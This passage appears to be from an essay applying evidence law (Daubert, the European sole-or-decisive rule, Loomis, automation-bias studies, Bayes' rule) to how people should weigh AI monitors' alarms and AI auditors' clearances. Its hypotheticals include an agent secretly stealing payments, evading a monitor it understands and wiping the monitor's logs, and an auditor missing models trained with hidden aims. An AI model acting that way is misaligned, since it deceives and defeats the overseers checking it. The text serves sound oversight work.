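Performance in a controlled test may not carry over to the field. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer had 18 certified dog teams search rooms in a church that contained no drugs or explosives. They told the handlers that the rooms might contain target scents and that pieces of red paper would mark some of the locations. In 144 searches, the handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false, and only 21 searches produced no alerts. Alerts were more common where there was paper. The experiment could not show whether the dogs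 were responding to their handlers or the handlers were seeing alerts because they expected them.

A monitor can go wrong in a similar way if its instructions mention that the agent is already under suspicion. Staged thefts may also be cruder than real ones, and an agent that knows how the monitor works may avoid whatever the monitor looks for. The director can reduce the problem by mixing staged thefts into the live payments without telling the monitor or the staff who run it. Someone should also investigate a random sample of the payments that raised no alarm. A company can do this because it can audit its own accounts, whereas the police can't search cars at random to see what their dogs have missed.

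The question before the Supreme Court was also limited. Aldo's alert permitted a search, and the search would show whether drugs were there. By analogy, a good test record justifies pulling the bank records after an alarm, but not scrapping the agent. The analogy is much weaker for a clearance, because if the release board accepts one, people start using the model and no search follows.

### The Daubert factors applied to a payments monitor

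**Testing.** The monitor is testable in principle, since staff can stage as many thefts as they like. They need to test whether it can tell when an agent is stealing in secret, in conditions like those at the company. The draft commentary on Rule 707 warns about "function creep", meaning the use of a system for a purpose its makers did not intend. If the vendor had built the monitor to find duplicate invoices, good results on that task would be almost no evidence that it can detect secret theft.

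**Error rate.** A monitor can miss a theft or flag an honest agent, so it has at least two error rates. Making it more sensitive usually lowers the first and raises the second, so the vendor must give both for the setting that the company will use. A small test can also fail to reveal a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 3 per cent, a test of 100 honest logs would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of producing no false alarms. A vendor that reports none therefore can't comfortably rule out a rate just under 3 per cent. At 1,000 honest logs a day, 3 per cent would mean 30 false alarms daily. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common theft is, which no test of this kind measures.

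**Standards.** A laboratory has written procedures for handling samples, and the equivalent for a monitor is a fixed model version, fixed instructions, a fixed alarm threshold and a list of who may change them. If someone changes any of these, the old error rates were measured on a different monitor. The committee would also have judges consider what records a system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output. A vendor that deletes its logs every week would do badly on this factor even if its monitor were excellent.

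**Peer review.** Academic publication is slow, so the vendor may have replaced the model before a paper about it appears. It is more useful for an outsider to repeat the tests on the current version. The draft commentary similarly directs judges to consider whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether those bodies and the opposing party can get access to it. A licence that forbids customers to publish test results should count against the vendor.

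**General acceptance** is the weakest of the five for AI. A monitor may be popular because it is cheap or bundled with something else. Wide acceptance has misled courts before. Courts heard evidence from microscopic hair comparison for decades before the FBI acknowledged in 2015 that its examiners had made erroneous statements in at least 90 per cent of the trial transcripts it had reviewed. When AI specialists have tested a monitor and accept it, their view deserves weight, mainly because of their tests.

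A monitor that does badly on these factors may still be worth considering. Courts exclude unreliable evidence partly because jurors may give it too much weight and can't investigate for themselves. The finance director can investigate, and calling the bank takes little effort, so even a crude monitor may be good enough to prompt a call.

### Why passing the test is not enough

*Daubert* allows some doubtful expert evidence because the Supreme Court expected the trial to test it. The Court called cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions "the traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence". The standard for admission can be fairly permissive because an expert who meets it will then face questions from the other side.

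An AI system that passes the reliability test then faces much less scrutiny than a human witness would. The committee acknowledged in its draft commentary that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern" and suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that machine output is reliable. Such a warning is better than nothing, but it doesn't help jurors work out whether the particular output in front of them is wrong.

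Suppose that in a careful test, the AI auditor that issued the release clearance found hidden aims in 80 of 100 models trained to have them. It would be foolish to keep its clearance from the release board, and if several other tests also found nothing, the clearance would be one more reason to release the model. But the auditor also cleared the other 20 models, and if the board has no other evidence, it has no way to catch the next model the auditor wrongly clears.

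## The European rule on evidence that is sole or decisive

American judges who apply *Daubert* decide whether a jury may hear an expert. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, mostly leaves that decision to national courts. If the defence at a criminal trial could not question a witness, the Court asks whether the trial as a whole was fair, and the answer depends heavily on how much of the case rested on that witness. An overseer who has let an untested report into the file faces much the same question.

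### Three questions about an absent witness

Article 6 of the Convention gives anyone charged with a crime the right to question the witnesses against them, or to have a lawyer do it. In a series of cases from 1996 on, the Court said that a conviction was unfair if it rested solely or decisively on someone the defence had never been able to question. Lawyers call this the "sole or decisive rule". The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011) is the judgment in which seventeen judges, sitting as the Grand Chamber, softened it. The Court now asks:

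1. Was there a good reason for the witness's absence?
2. Was the witness's statement the sole or decisive evidence against the defendant?
3. If so, were there enough counterbalancing factors to make up for the missing questioning?

Death is a good reason for a witness not to testify. Fear can be one, but the trial court has to find out what the witness is afraid of and whether they would testify anonymously or behind a screen. If the defence has never questioned the witness, reading out their statement must be a last resort. Since 2015 the lack of a good reason has not made a trial unfair by itself, though it still counts heavily. A defendant who frightened the witness into silence cannot complain that the statement was used, even if it is the only evidence.

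The Court defined "decisive" narrowly, as evidence "likely to be determinative of the outcome of the case", in answer to British judges who had objected that almost any evidence makes a conviction more likely. Suppose a woman tells the police that her neighbour committed a burglary, and then dies. If the police have nothing else, her statement is the sole evidence. If they also have a blurred video of someone of his build, her statement is no longer the sole evidence but is probably still decisive. If they find his fingerprints on the safe and the stolen jewellery in his flat, a court would probably convict him without her statement, so it is not decisive.

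Under the third question, the more a conviction depends on an untested statement, the stronger the counterbalancing factors must be. The statement must also be "sufficiently reliable given its importance in the case". Since 2015 the Court has also looked for these factors when it cannot tell whether a statement was decisive but is satisfied that it carried significant weight.

### A doctor, a stabbing and a robbery

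Two patients accused Imad Al-Khawaja, a doctor in England, of indecently assaulting them in June 2003 while they were under hypnosis. One, known as S.T., killed herself before the trial for unrelated reasons, and the jury heard her police statement read aloud. The judge who admitted it had remarked "no statement, no count one", so the Court accepted that it was decisive. But the other patient testified and answered the defence's questions. Her account was strikingly similar to S.T.'s, and nobody alleged that the two women had colluded. Two friends whom S.T. had told soon after the consultation also testified, and their versions differed from her statement only in small ways. The Court found no violation, by fifteen votes to two.

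In May 2004, someone stabbed a man three times in the back during a fight near a London restaurant. The victim had been facing the defendant, Ali Tahery, and did not see who did it. Nobody the police questioned at the scene claimed to have seen Tahery stab him, but two days later one man said he had seen it. He was too frightened to testify before the jury, even behind a screen, so the prosecution read out his statement. Other evidence looked bad for Tahery, who admitted handling the knife and had lied to the police about two other attackers, but none of it showed that he had stabbed anyone. The trial judge warned the jury fully and carefully about relying on a witness they had not seen. The Court unanimously found a violation. It held that neither the warning nor Tahery's chance to give his own account was enough, because no other witness was able or willing to say what had happened.

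Both witnesses had a good reason for being absent, and both statements were decisive. Al-Khawaja's conviction stood because a second woman, whom his lawyers could question, described the same conduct from her own experience. S.T.'s friends gave weaker support because, as the trial judge told the jury, they knew only what she had told them and so were not independent evidence that it was true.

The Court called S.T.'s statement decisive despite the strong supporting evidence, most likely because the other patient's evidence made S.T. easier to believe but could not replace her statement. The other patient had not been at S.T.'s consultation. In the burglary example, the fingerprints and jewellery could replace the neighbour's statement. This difference matters for AI reports too, because evidence that a monitor is usually right makes its alarm more believable without showing independently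 that this agent did anything.

In the third case, a German court convicted a man named Schatschaschwili of two robberies. The victims of the first, in Kassel, testified at his trial. The only eyewitnesses to the second, in Göttingen, were its victims, two women from Latvia. According to the European Court of Human Rights, they phoned a friend that evening, told a neighbour the next day and soon went home to Latvia. Before they left, an investigating judge questioned them without Schatschaschwili or a lawyer for him present. They later refused to attend the trial, and a plan to question them in Latvia failed.

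A smaller panel of judges found no violation in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2014), but the Grand Chamber found one in December 2015. Hirvelä, Popović and colleagues (2015), in *Case of Schatschaschwili v. Germany*, a joint dissent by six judges, agreed with the majority on the principles, on the good reason for the women's absence and on the decisive importance of their statements. The disagreement was about the counterbalancing factors, which were:

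- how carefully the trial court had examined the absent witnesses' credibility and the reliability of their statements
- how strong the other evidence against the defendant was
- what the authorities had done to make up for the missing questioning, in particular whether a defence lawyer had been able to question the witnesses before the trial.

Both the majority and the dissenters thought the German court had been careful. The dissenters considered the other evidence very strong. Location data and two recorded phone calls put Schatschaschwili at the flat and showed that he had jumped from the balcony to chase one of the women, which he admitted. The Kassel robbery was also very similar. The majority found this evidence less convincing, with some reason, since the phone evidence could not show what had happened inside the flat, and the friend and the neighbour knew only what the women had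 told them.

All the judges gave great weight to the absence of a defence lawyer when the women were questioned. In the majority's view, the authorities had assumed, when they questioned the women, that they would not be available for the trial, and had still left the defence out. The dissenters replied that a video hearing from Latvia had seemed perfectly possible at the time. A judge who dissented at the 2014 stage of the case went further than either group. According to the European Court of Human Rights, that judge doubted that using the statements had been a last resort, given how little the authorities had done to get the women to testify.

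### The quarrel between London and Strasbourg

In January 2009, before the Grand Chamber took up their cases, a smaller panel had ruled in favour of both Al-Khawaja and Tahery. It doubted that any counterbalancing factors could justify a conviction that rested on an untested statement, unless the defendant had scared the witness out of testifying. That December the UK Supreme Court refused to follow it. One of the appeals concerned Peter Rice, who had identified his attackers to the police and then died of an unrelated cause. A lower court had found his statement decisive, but the Supreme Court upheld the convictions.

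In *R v Horncastle and others*, Phillips (2009), with the agreement of the other six judges, thought the Strasbourg rule produced a paradox: "The more cogent the evidence the less it can be relied upon." In his example, a visitor to London sees a driver kill a cyclist and speed off. He gives the police the car's registration number, make and colour, and says that the driver had a beard. He then dies in a road accident. The police find that the car with that number matches his description, and that its owner has a beard and won't say where he was. Phillips saw no good reason why a court should be unable to convict the owner.

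He also objected on practical grounds that jurors would need to perform "mental gymnastics" to treat a statement as support without letting it decide the case, so judges would end up excluding it. He thought English law already protected defendants well enough. The judge must stop a trial that depends on an absent witness's statement if the statement is too unconvincing to support a safe conviction. The defence may attack the absent witness's credibility with material it could not have used against a witness in court, and it can usually get the prosecution to investigate the absent witness.

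JUSTICE, a human rights organisation that intervened in Strasbourg, denied that there was a paradox. It argued that a statement does not become more convincing because the prosecution has no other evidence, and that a case can look unanswerable to people who have heard only one side. The European Court of Human Rights largely accepted this in 2011. It said that the rule reflected a greater need for safeguards when the evidence is more important, and did not assume that untested evidence is unreliable. But it gave up the automatic bar, which it thought would be "a blunt and indiscriminate instrument".

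The hit-and-run example is less of a problem for the Strasbourg rule than Phillips suggests. The visitor's statement is persuasive because the police checked it. If he had misremembered the number, it would probably not have led them to a car of the right make and colour with a bearded owner. Their check was in effect a counterbalancing factor. But the match shows only that he had seen the car, not that the car hit anyone. An AI monitor can likewise copy every account number correctly from the log and still be wrong that there was a theft.

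Two of the Strasbourg judges, Sajó and Karakaş, thought the Court had given up too much. They argued that the Convention lists questioning witnesses as a minimum right because the prosecution is so much more powerful than the accused, and that weighing this right again, against society's interest in punishing criminals, gives the prosecution back the advantage the right was meant to offset. They pointed out that the English safeguards had failed in both cases before the Court, since the judge's directions to Al-Khawaja's jury had been deficient and Tahery's trial had been unfair. They would also have defined decisive evidence differently, as evidence without which the authorities could not have brought the case.

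The majority answered that the Court had always judged the fairness of a trial as a whole, weighing the interests of the defence, victims, witnesses and the public, and that convictions of this kind would get "the most searching scrutiny". This view has prevailed. In *Case of Horncastle and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. Counsel's *Horncastle and others v United Kingdom*, a short case note, adds that the Court refused to make prosecutors show that decisive evidence was reliable before it could fairly be admitted. The test is now routine, and in a March judgment the European Court of Human Rights (2026) used a table with columns for the reasons for a witness's absence, the counterbalancing factors and the overall fairness of the trial.

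The dissenters were right about the drawback of flexibility, though. In *Schatschaschwili*, judges who agreed on every principle reached opposite conclusions from the same facts, even though they had no stake in the result. A developer's release board may badly want to release its model, and a flexible test makes it easy for the board to find that its checks were sufficient.

### The three questions applied to AI reports

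The European Court of Human Rights already applies this approach to expert witnesses, anonymous witnesses and sometimes documents. In June 2025 it found a violation in an Italian case where an appeal court had overturned an acquittal without rehearing the experts whose evidence was decisive. Applying the approach to an AI monitor or auditor is only an analogy, but the questions carry over quite well.

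The first question about an AI report is whether testing it was impossible or somebody merely skipped it. If the payments monitor's vendor has deleted the model that raised the alarm, testing is now impossible, but only because of the vendor's choice. Under English law, prosecutors cannot use an absent witness's statement if they caused the absence to stop the witness from testifying. By the same logic, a developer that deletes its AI auditor so that nobody can examine a favourable clearance should not be allowed to rely on that clearance. Similarly, following the rule about frightened witnesses, if the payments agent had itself wiped the monitor's logs, the lack of testing would be no argument for leaving the agent switched on.

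*Schatschaschwili* suggests a duty to plan ahead. If the vendor has announced that it will retire the model on Friday, the director's staff should finish their reruns by Thursday. When full access is impossible, the staff may still be able to get partial access, just as a frightened witness might agree to testify behind a screen. A vendor that refuses to hand over its model could still run the staff's altered payment logs and return the results. Urgency is a good reason to skip these checks only while it lasts, so an evening deadline does not justify skipping them a week later.

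The second question is whether the decision would have stood without the report. A jury cannot forget what it has heard, but a release board can come close to testing this directly. It can remove the clearance from the file, give the rest to two colleagues who have not seen the clearance, and ask what they would decide. The board must also remove anything that only repeats the clearance, such as a manager's summary, which is no more independent than S.T.'s friends were. Evidence that people found by following up a report can stay. The bank's records, for example, show where the money went regardless of why the finance director asked for them.

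Deleting reports one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose three AI auditors built on the same model all clear the new system. The board could delete any one clearance and still have two left, so none would seem decisive. The board should delete together all the reports that might be wrong for the same reason.

The board should also ask the question separately for each claim. In *Jaupi v. Albania* (2025), the Court found a violation over a man's conviction for attempted murder but not over his conviction for murder. Likewise, once the finance director has the bank's records, the payments alarm may be decisive only on whether the agent acted deliberately.

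If a report turns out to be decisive, or the two colleagues cannot agree on whether it is, the third question is whether there are counterbalancing checks. Tahery's trial shows how little a warning does alone. The judge gave his jury a good warning about the particular witness, and a standard line at the foot of a dashboard saying that AI output may contain errors is weaker than that. Al-Khawaja's trial is a better guide. It shows that the most useful thing the finance director could find is someone who independently noticed something wrong and can answer questions about it, such as a purchasing clerk who had queried an unfamiliar supplier before the alarm.

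### Where the comparison with a criminal trial breaks down

The Strasbourg judges gave two reasons for being wary of decisive untested evidence. It may be false or mistaken, however convincing it looks, and a defendant who cannot challenge it has no real chance to put up a defence. Only the first reason applies to AI reports in general. The second, like Coleman's dignity argument, needs a human defendant, and nobody is accused when an auditor clears a model. Many oversight decisions therefore depend only on accuracy, and for those the dissenters' best argument loses its force. That argument, borrowed from *Crawford*, is that a court may not skip questioning a witness because the testimony is obviously reliable, any more than it may skip the jury because the defendant is obviously guilty. But if the finance director has other proof that an alarm about the agent is correct, accepting the alarm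 without questioning the monitor wrongs nobody. If the alarm named an accounts clerk, however, the clerk should get a chance to answer it, whether or not a law on automated decisions requires one.

Criminal courts also presume that the defendant is innocent. Phillips describes two aims of a fair trial, acquitting the innocent and convicting the guilty, and gives the first more weight when they conflict. The European rule also favours the defendant. A convicted person can complain to Strasbourg about untested prosecution evidence, but a prosecutor cannot complain there that an acquittal rested on an untested alibi. An overseer who copied the rule exactly would examine every alarm closely and let clearances through. That would be the wrong way round for the release board, because a false clearance could put a dangerous model into public use, while a false alarm would probably delay the developer.

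The presumption of innocence also tells a court to acquit when the evidence is insufficient. The deletion test needs a similar default, but safety decisions don't come with one. If the board releases a model by default unless someone finds a fault, deleting the clearance changes nothing, so the clearance never counts as decisive and nobody has to check it. If the board holds every model back until someone shows that it is safe, the same clearance may be decisive. A developer in a hurry could avoid the test by choosing the first default. The board should therefore write down, before the auditor starts work, what it will do without any AI report. If the model could cause serious harm, the default should be to hold it back.

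A jury must also either convict or acquit, while overseers can usually do something in between. The finance director can limit the agent to suppliers it has paid before while staff test the alarm, and even an untested alarm may well justify that limit. The review panel can keep the model that deleted records away from live data while the panel searches the logs. If the model's excuse turns out to be true, the company will have lost a few days of its work.

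## Rules against acting on a machine's output alone, and how well they hold

After a trial, the European Court of Human Rights asks how much of a conviction rested on a witness nobody could question. Other courts and lawmakers have written rules specifically for machine output. A typical rule lets an official consider a score or a match but forbids acting on it alone. An official can often comply by adding something to the file without ever doubting the machine, so such a rule would help the finance director with the payments alarm less than it seems to.

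### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a person with others who have similar histories. It rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge told him about the rating and refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record and the risk scores. The sentences came to eleven years, including six in confinement.

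Loomis objected that he couldn't check his COMPAS scores because the program's maker, Northpointe, kept its method secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may use them to help assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but not as the determinative factor. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must include warnings, among them that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

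Chief Justice Roggensack insisted in a separate opinion that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. This resembles the distinction between admitting evidence and treating it as decisive, and it is just as hard for outsiders to enforce.

At a later hearing in Loomis's case, the sentencing judge said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But that concession shows only that the other factors could justify the sentence, not that they would have led this judge to impose it. The only evidence for that was the judge's own account, given while Loomis was challenging the decision. The same caution applies when a release board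 says it would have released a model even without the AI's clearance. A much better test is to ask two colleagues who have not seen the clearance whether they would release the model.

In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin said that, other things being equal, a high score will make a light sentence much less likely, even if the judge has read about the score's limits.

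Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers, and they had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief. She would have required sentencing judges to put their reasoning about the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This requirement is stronger than a printed warning, because a judge can't meet it just by receiving a document.

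### When the score is already the decision

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies might try to avoid this rule by having one firm produce a score and an employee at another firm sign the decision.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after getting unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

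The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this division in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Producing such a score is therefore prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, there must be safeguards, including the chance to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

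The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would have to, but it generally lacks the information to do so.

The ruling depends on what usually happens after the machine gives its answer, regardless of who signs the decision. An overseer can apply the same test. Suppose the payments monitor's contract says that customers make all decisions, but the finance director's staff shut down the agent after 99 of 100 alarms. In practice, whoever chose the monitor's alarm threshold is deciding when the agent stops. That may be acceptable if the monitor is very accurate, but the company should then judge the monitor as a system that makes decisions. The CJEU did not say how often a customer must follow a score before the customer counts as drawing strongly on it.

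### Two people to confirm a match

The EU's AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a video with a database). According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement doesn't cover police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so some of the most important uses could be exempt.

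The two-person rule does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but that July the European Union adopted an amending law that delayed it until December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then fall under the rule only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards, so a private operator could use an old system for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

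Two other provisions concern the police. The European Union (2024) forbids them to make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a match from recorded material. This ban will also apply from December 2027. A similar ban for live identification in public places has applied since February 2025.

The word "separately" matters in the two-person rule, because a second person who knows the first one's answer adds little. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI ran a fingerprint from a bag of detonators through its computer system, which returned a list of possible matches. An examiner matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more examiners confirmed the match, and so did a court-appointed expert for Mayfield. All four were wrong, and the Spanish police traced the print to another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general later explained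 that searching a huge database had produced a print unusually similar to the right one. The FBI's verifiers also knew the first examiner's conclusion.

The AI Act's preamble suggests that automatically recording the two checks in the system's logs could be enough, and it allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. But the logs can't prove that either person looked carefully before pressing a button.

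### Face matches and wrongful arrests

Many American police forces tell officers to treat a facial recognition match as a lead that they must corroborate before an arrest. *Arrested by AI* (2025), an investigation by The Washington Post, examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy.

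The newspaper counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a face match. Basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, could probably have cleared most of them before the arrest. In New Jersey, officers arrested Nijeer Parks even though the culprit had left fingerprints and DNA behind. Eight is a minimum, because reporters have described more cases since and police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. Nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow, so the count can't be converted into an error rate.

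The evidence officers accepted as corroboration is more revealing than the count. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after software matched a frame from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photo. The apparent second source was a security contractor who had picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had not seen the theft, only the same video.

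In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. This time the victim, a real eyewitness, had chosen her picture. But the software had selected her because she resembled the woman on the video, so any witness to the crime was likely to find her familiar. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was arrested, and the woman on the video was not visibly pregnant. Detroit's policy already treated a match as only a lead.

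The photo line-up fails to corroborate the match because an innocent person who looks like the culprit can cause both to go wrong. Under Detroit's June 2024 settlement with Williams, police there may no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a match plus a line-up that follows directly from it. Before they hold a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that connects the suspect to the crime. The settlement also required training and an audit of past cases in which police had used a match to get an arrest warrant.

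Most police forces have no such rule about line-ups. In New York in 2025, a woman picked Trevis Williams from a line-up after a face match, and police arrested him on suspicion of exposing himself to her. Because she had picked him, the officers could honestly say they had not acted on the match alone. But he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away.

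Sometimes the human check on a facial recognition match is only a second look at the face. After software suggested Angela Lipps as a match for a bank fraud suspect, a detective in Fargo, North Dakota, compared pictures of the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos. He wrote that her features, build and hair appeared to match. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee, where she lived, at the time of the fraud. Checking those records at the start could have exposed the mistake, because they don't depend on her appearance.

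By the same reasoning, a colleague who rereads the log that set off the payments alarm is a weak check on the monitor, because the same misleading entries may lead both to the same error.

### What people do once a machine has answered

The wrongful arrests that make the news are cases that went badly wrong, so they can't show how often people defer to a machine. Researchers can measure this in experiments, where they know which of the machine's answers are false.

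Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced ones dropped from 82 to 45 per cent. Expertise helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who could examine the X-rays themselves, misjudged more than half of those with wrong suggestions.

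Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce over-reliance on a machine. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with crews of two in simulated flights. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid when other instruments contradicted it, and just as likely to miss a problem the aid had not flagged. Training about automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine, reduced the first kind of error but not the second. The AI Act requires that human overseers be able to remain aware of this bias. If the result carries over to AI oversight, that awareness will do more to stop people acting on false alarms than to help them notice what a monitor has missed.

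The crews worked together, however, so the experiment doesn't tell us how well two people would do if neither knew the other's answer.

Giving reviewers an explanation seems an obvious remedy. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people recruited online. Each participant saw eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it, along with an AI system's verdict on each claim and how certain the system was. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third neither. All participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

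| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But participants without an explanation were much more likely to open every document. An explanation may have felt like a substitute for the evidence. This is risky because an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*).

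Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence helped people evaluate the AI system successfully. The experiment can't establish this, because it had no comparison group without the evidence. Even with the evidence one click away, people accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts, though they faced no consequences for rejecting one. An overseer who faces angry suppliers for stopping the agent would probably find it harder to reject a verdict.

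The experiment suggests that people check sources more often when checking is convenient. Only three participants never opened a document. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people followed the links 10 to 28 per cent of the time. Embedding the documents in the screen may explain much of the difference, though the tasks also differed. The finance director should see the relevant bank entries beside the alarm, without having to request them from another department.

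People don't always defer to a machine's output. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied Kentucky after a 2011 law required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. Judges often overrode the recommendation that came with the score, and the law's effect faded as they returned to their old habits. But ignoring the machine is no better than obeying it if a reviewer rejects correct and incorrect answers alike. Review is useful to the extent that people accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. In the fact-checking experiment, that gap was 38 percentage points overall, which is much better than nothing but far from a reliable check.

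### Making human review more than a formality

One promising method is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people stop and think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with help from an AI system. Together, these methods led people to follow bad advice less often than simply showing them an explanation did. People liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses review software by asking staff what they prefer may well choose badly.

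Reviewers who answer before seeing an AI's advice may resist that advice even when it is right. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. For the payments alarm, this resistance might be acceptable if the director can pause the agent with little harm while somebody fetches more evidence. Answering first would be a poor choice where the monitor is nearly always right and a delay is dangerous.

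Reviewers also need the right skill, which everyday use of a system does not guarantee. White and colleagues, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), asked people to find a person in lists of similar faces that passport software had produced. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the software daily at work did no better, but specialist examiners with extensive training did 20 percentage points better. The "competence" that the AI Act requires should therefore be judged by a score on a test like this one rather than by job title or years in the post.

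An overseer cannot learn from any of these measures whether the reviewers in a particular company are doing their job. How often the reviewers disagree with the machine is some evidence. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, so an office that never disagreed would deserve a closer look. But a reviewer may confirm 98 of 100 alarms either through carelessness or because the monitor is very accurate.

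Planted errors can show whether reviewers are really checking the monitor's output or just completing the paperwork. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. The finance director's staff could slip 20 false alarms into the monitor's output, each with records that show the payment was legitimate. If the reviewers approve 15 of them, they have caught only a quarter, however complete their paperwork is. The company should also plant false clearances, in which the output reports nothing wrong but the logs contain a staged theft. Reviewers will probably do worse on these, since nothing on the screen prompts them to look.

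## How far a report should move a decision

However carefully a reviewer checks an alarm, somebody still has to decide how far to believe it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change that a report should make. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of the use of probability in trials, gives a version of the rule that comes to this:

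odds after the report = likelihood ratio × odds before the report

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a report is if its claim is true than if it is false. If a monitor flags guilty agents nine times as often as innocent ones, a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by nine. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### Why most of a good monitor's alarms can be false

Suppose the payments agent misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, where a session is one run of work. The monitor raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those sessions and in 0.1 per cent of the honest ones. Its likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 0.1, or 900, which is very good. An alarm therefore raises the odds of misbehaviour from 1 to 9,999 to 900 to 9,999, or about 1 to 11, so the chance that the agent misbehaved is still only about 8 per cent.

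Counting sessions gives the same answer. In a million sessions there are 100 cases of misconduct, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest sessions. So 90 of the roughly 1,090 alarms are true.

The finance director might commit what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy by concluding that this alarm is 99.9 per cent certain because the monitor flags only one honest session in a thousand. In the encyclopedia's example, blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 5 per cent of unrelated people would match by coincidence. If the chance that the blood was the defendant's was 1 per cent before the test, it is about 17 per cent afterwards, not 95 per cent.

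Eleven out of twelve such alarms are false, but it would also be a mistake to ignore this one, because it has raised the chance of misconduct more than 800-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds, and the director may know something that changes them. Suppose a purchasing clerk had queried an unfamiliar supplier before the alarm, and one in a hundred such queries involves misconduct by the agent. The odds of misconduct before the alarm are then 1 to 99, and the same alarm raises them to about 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent.

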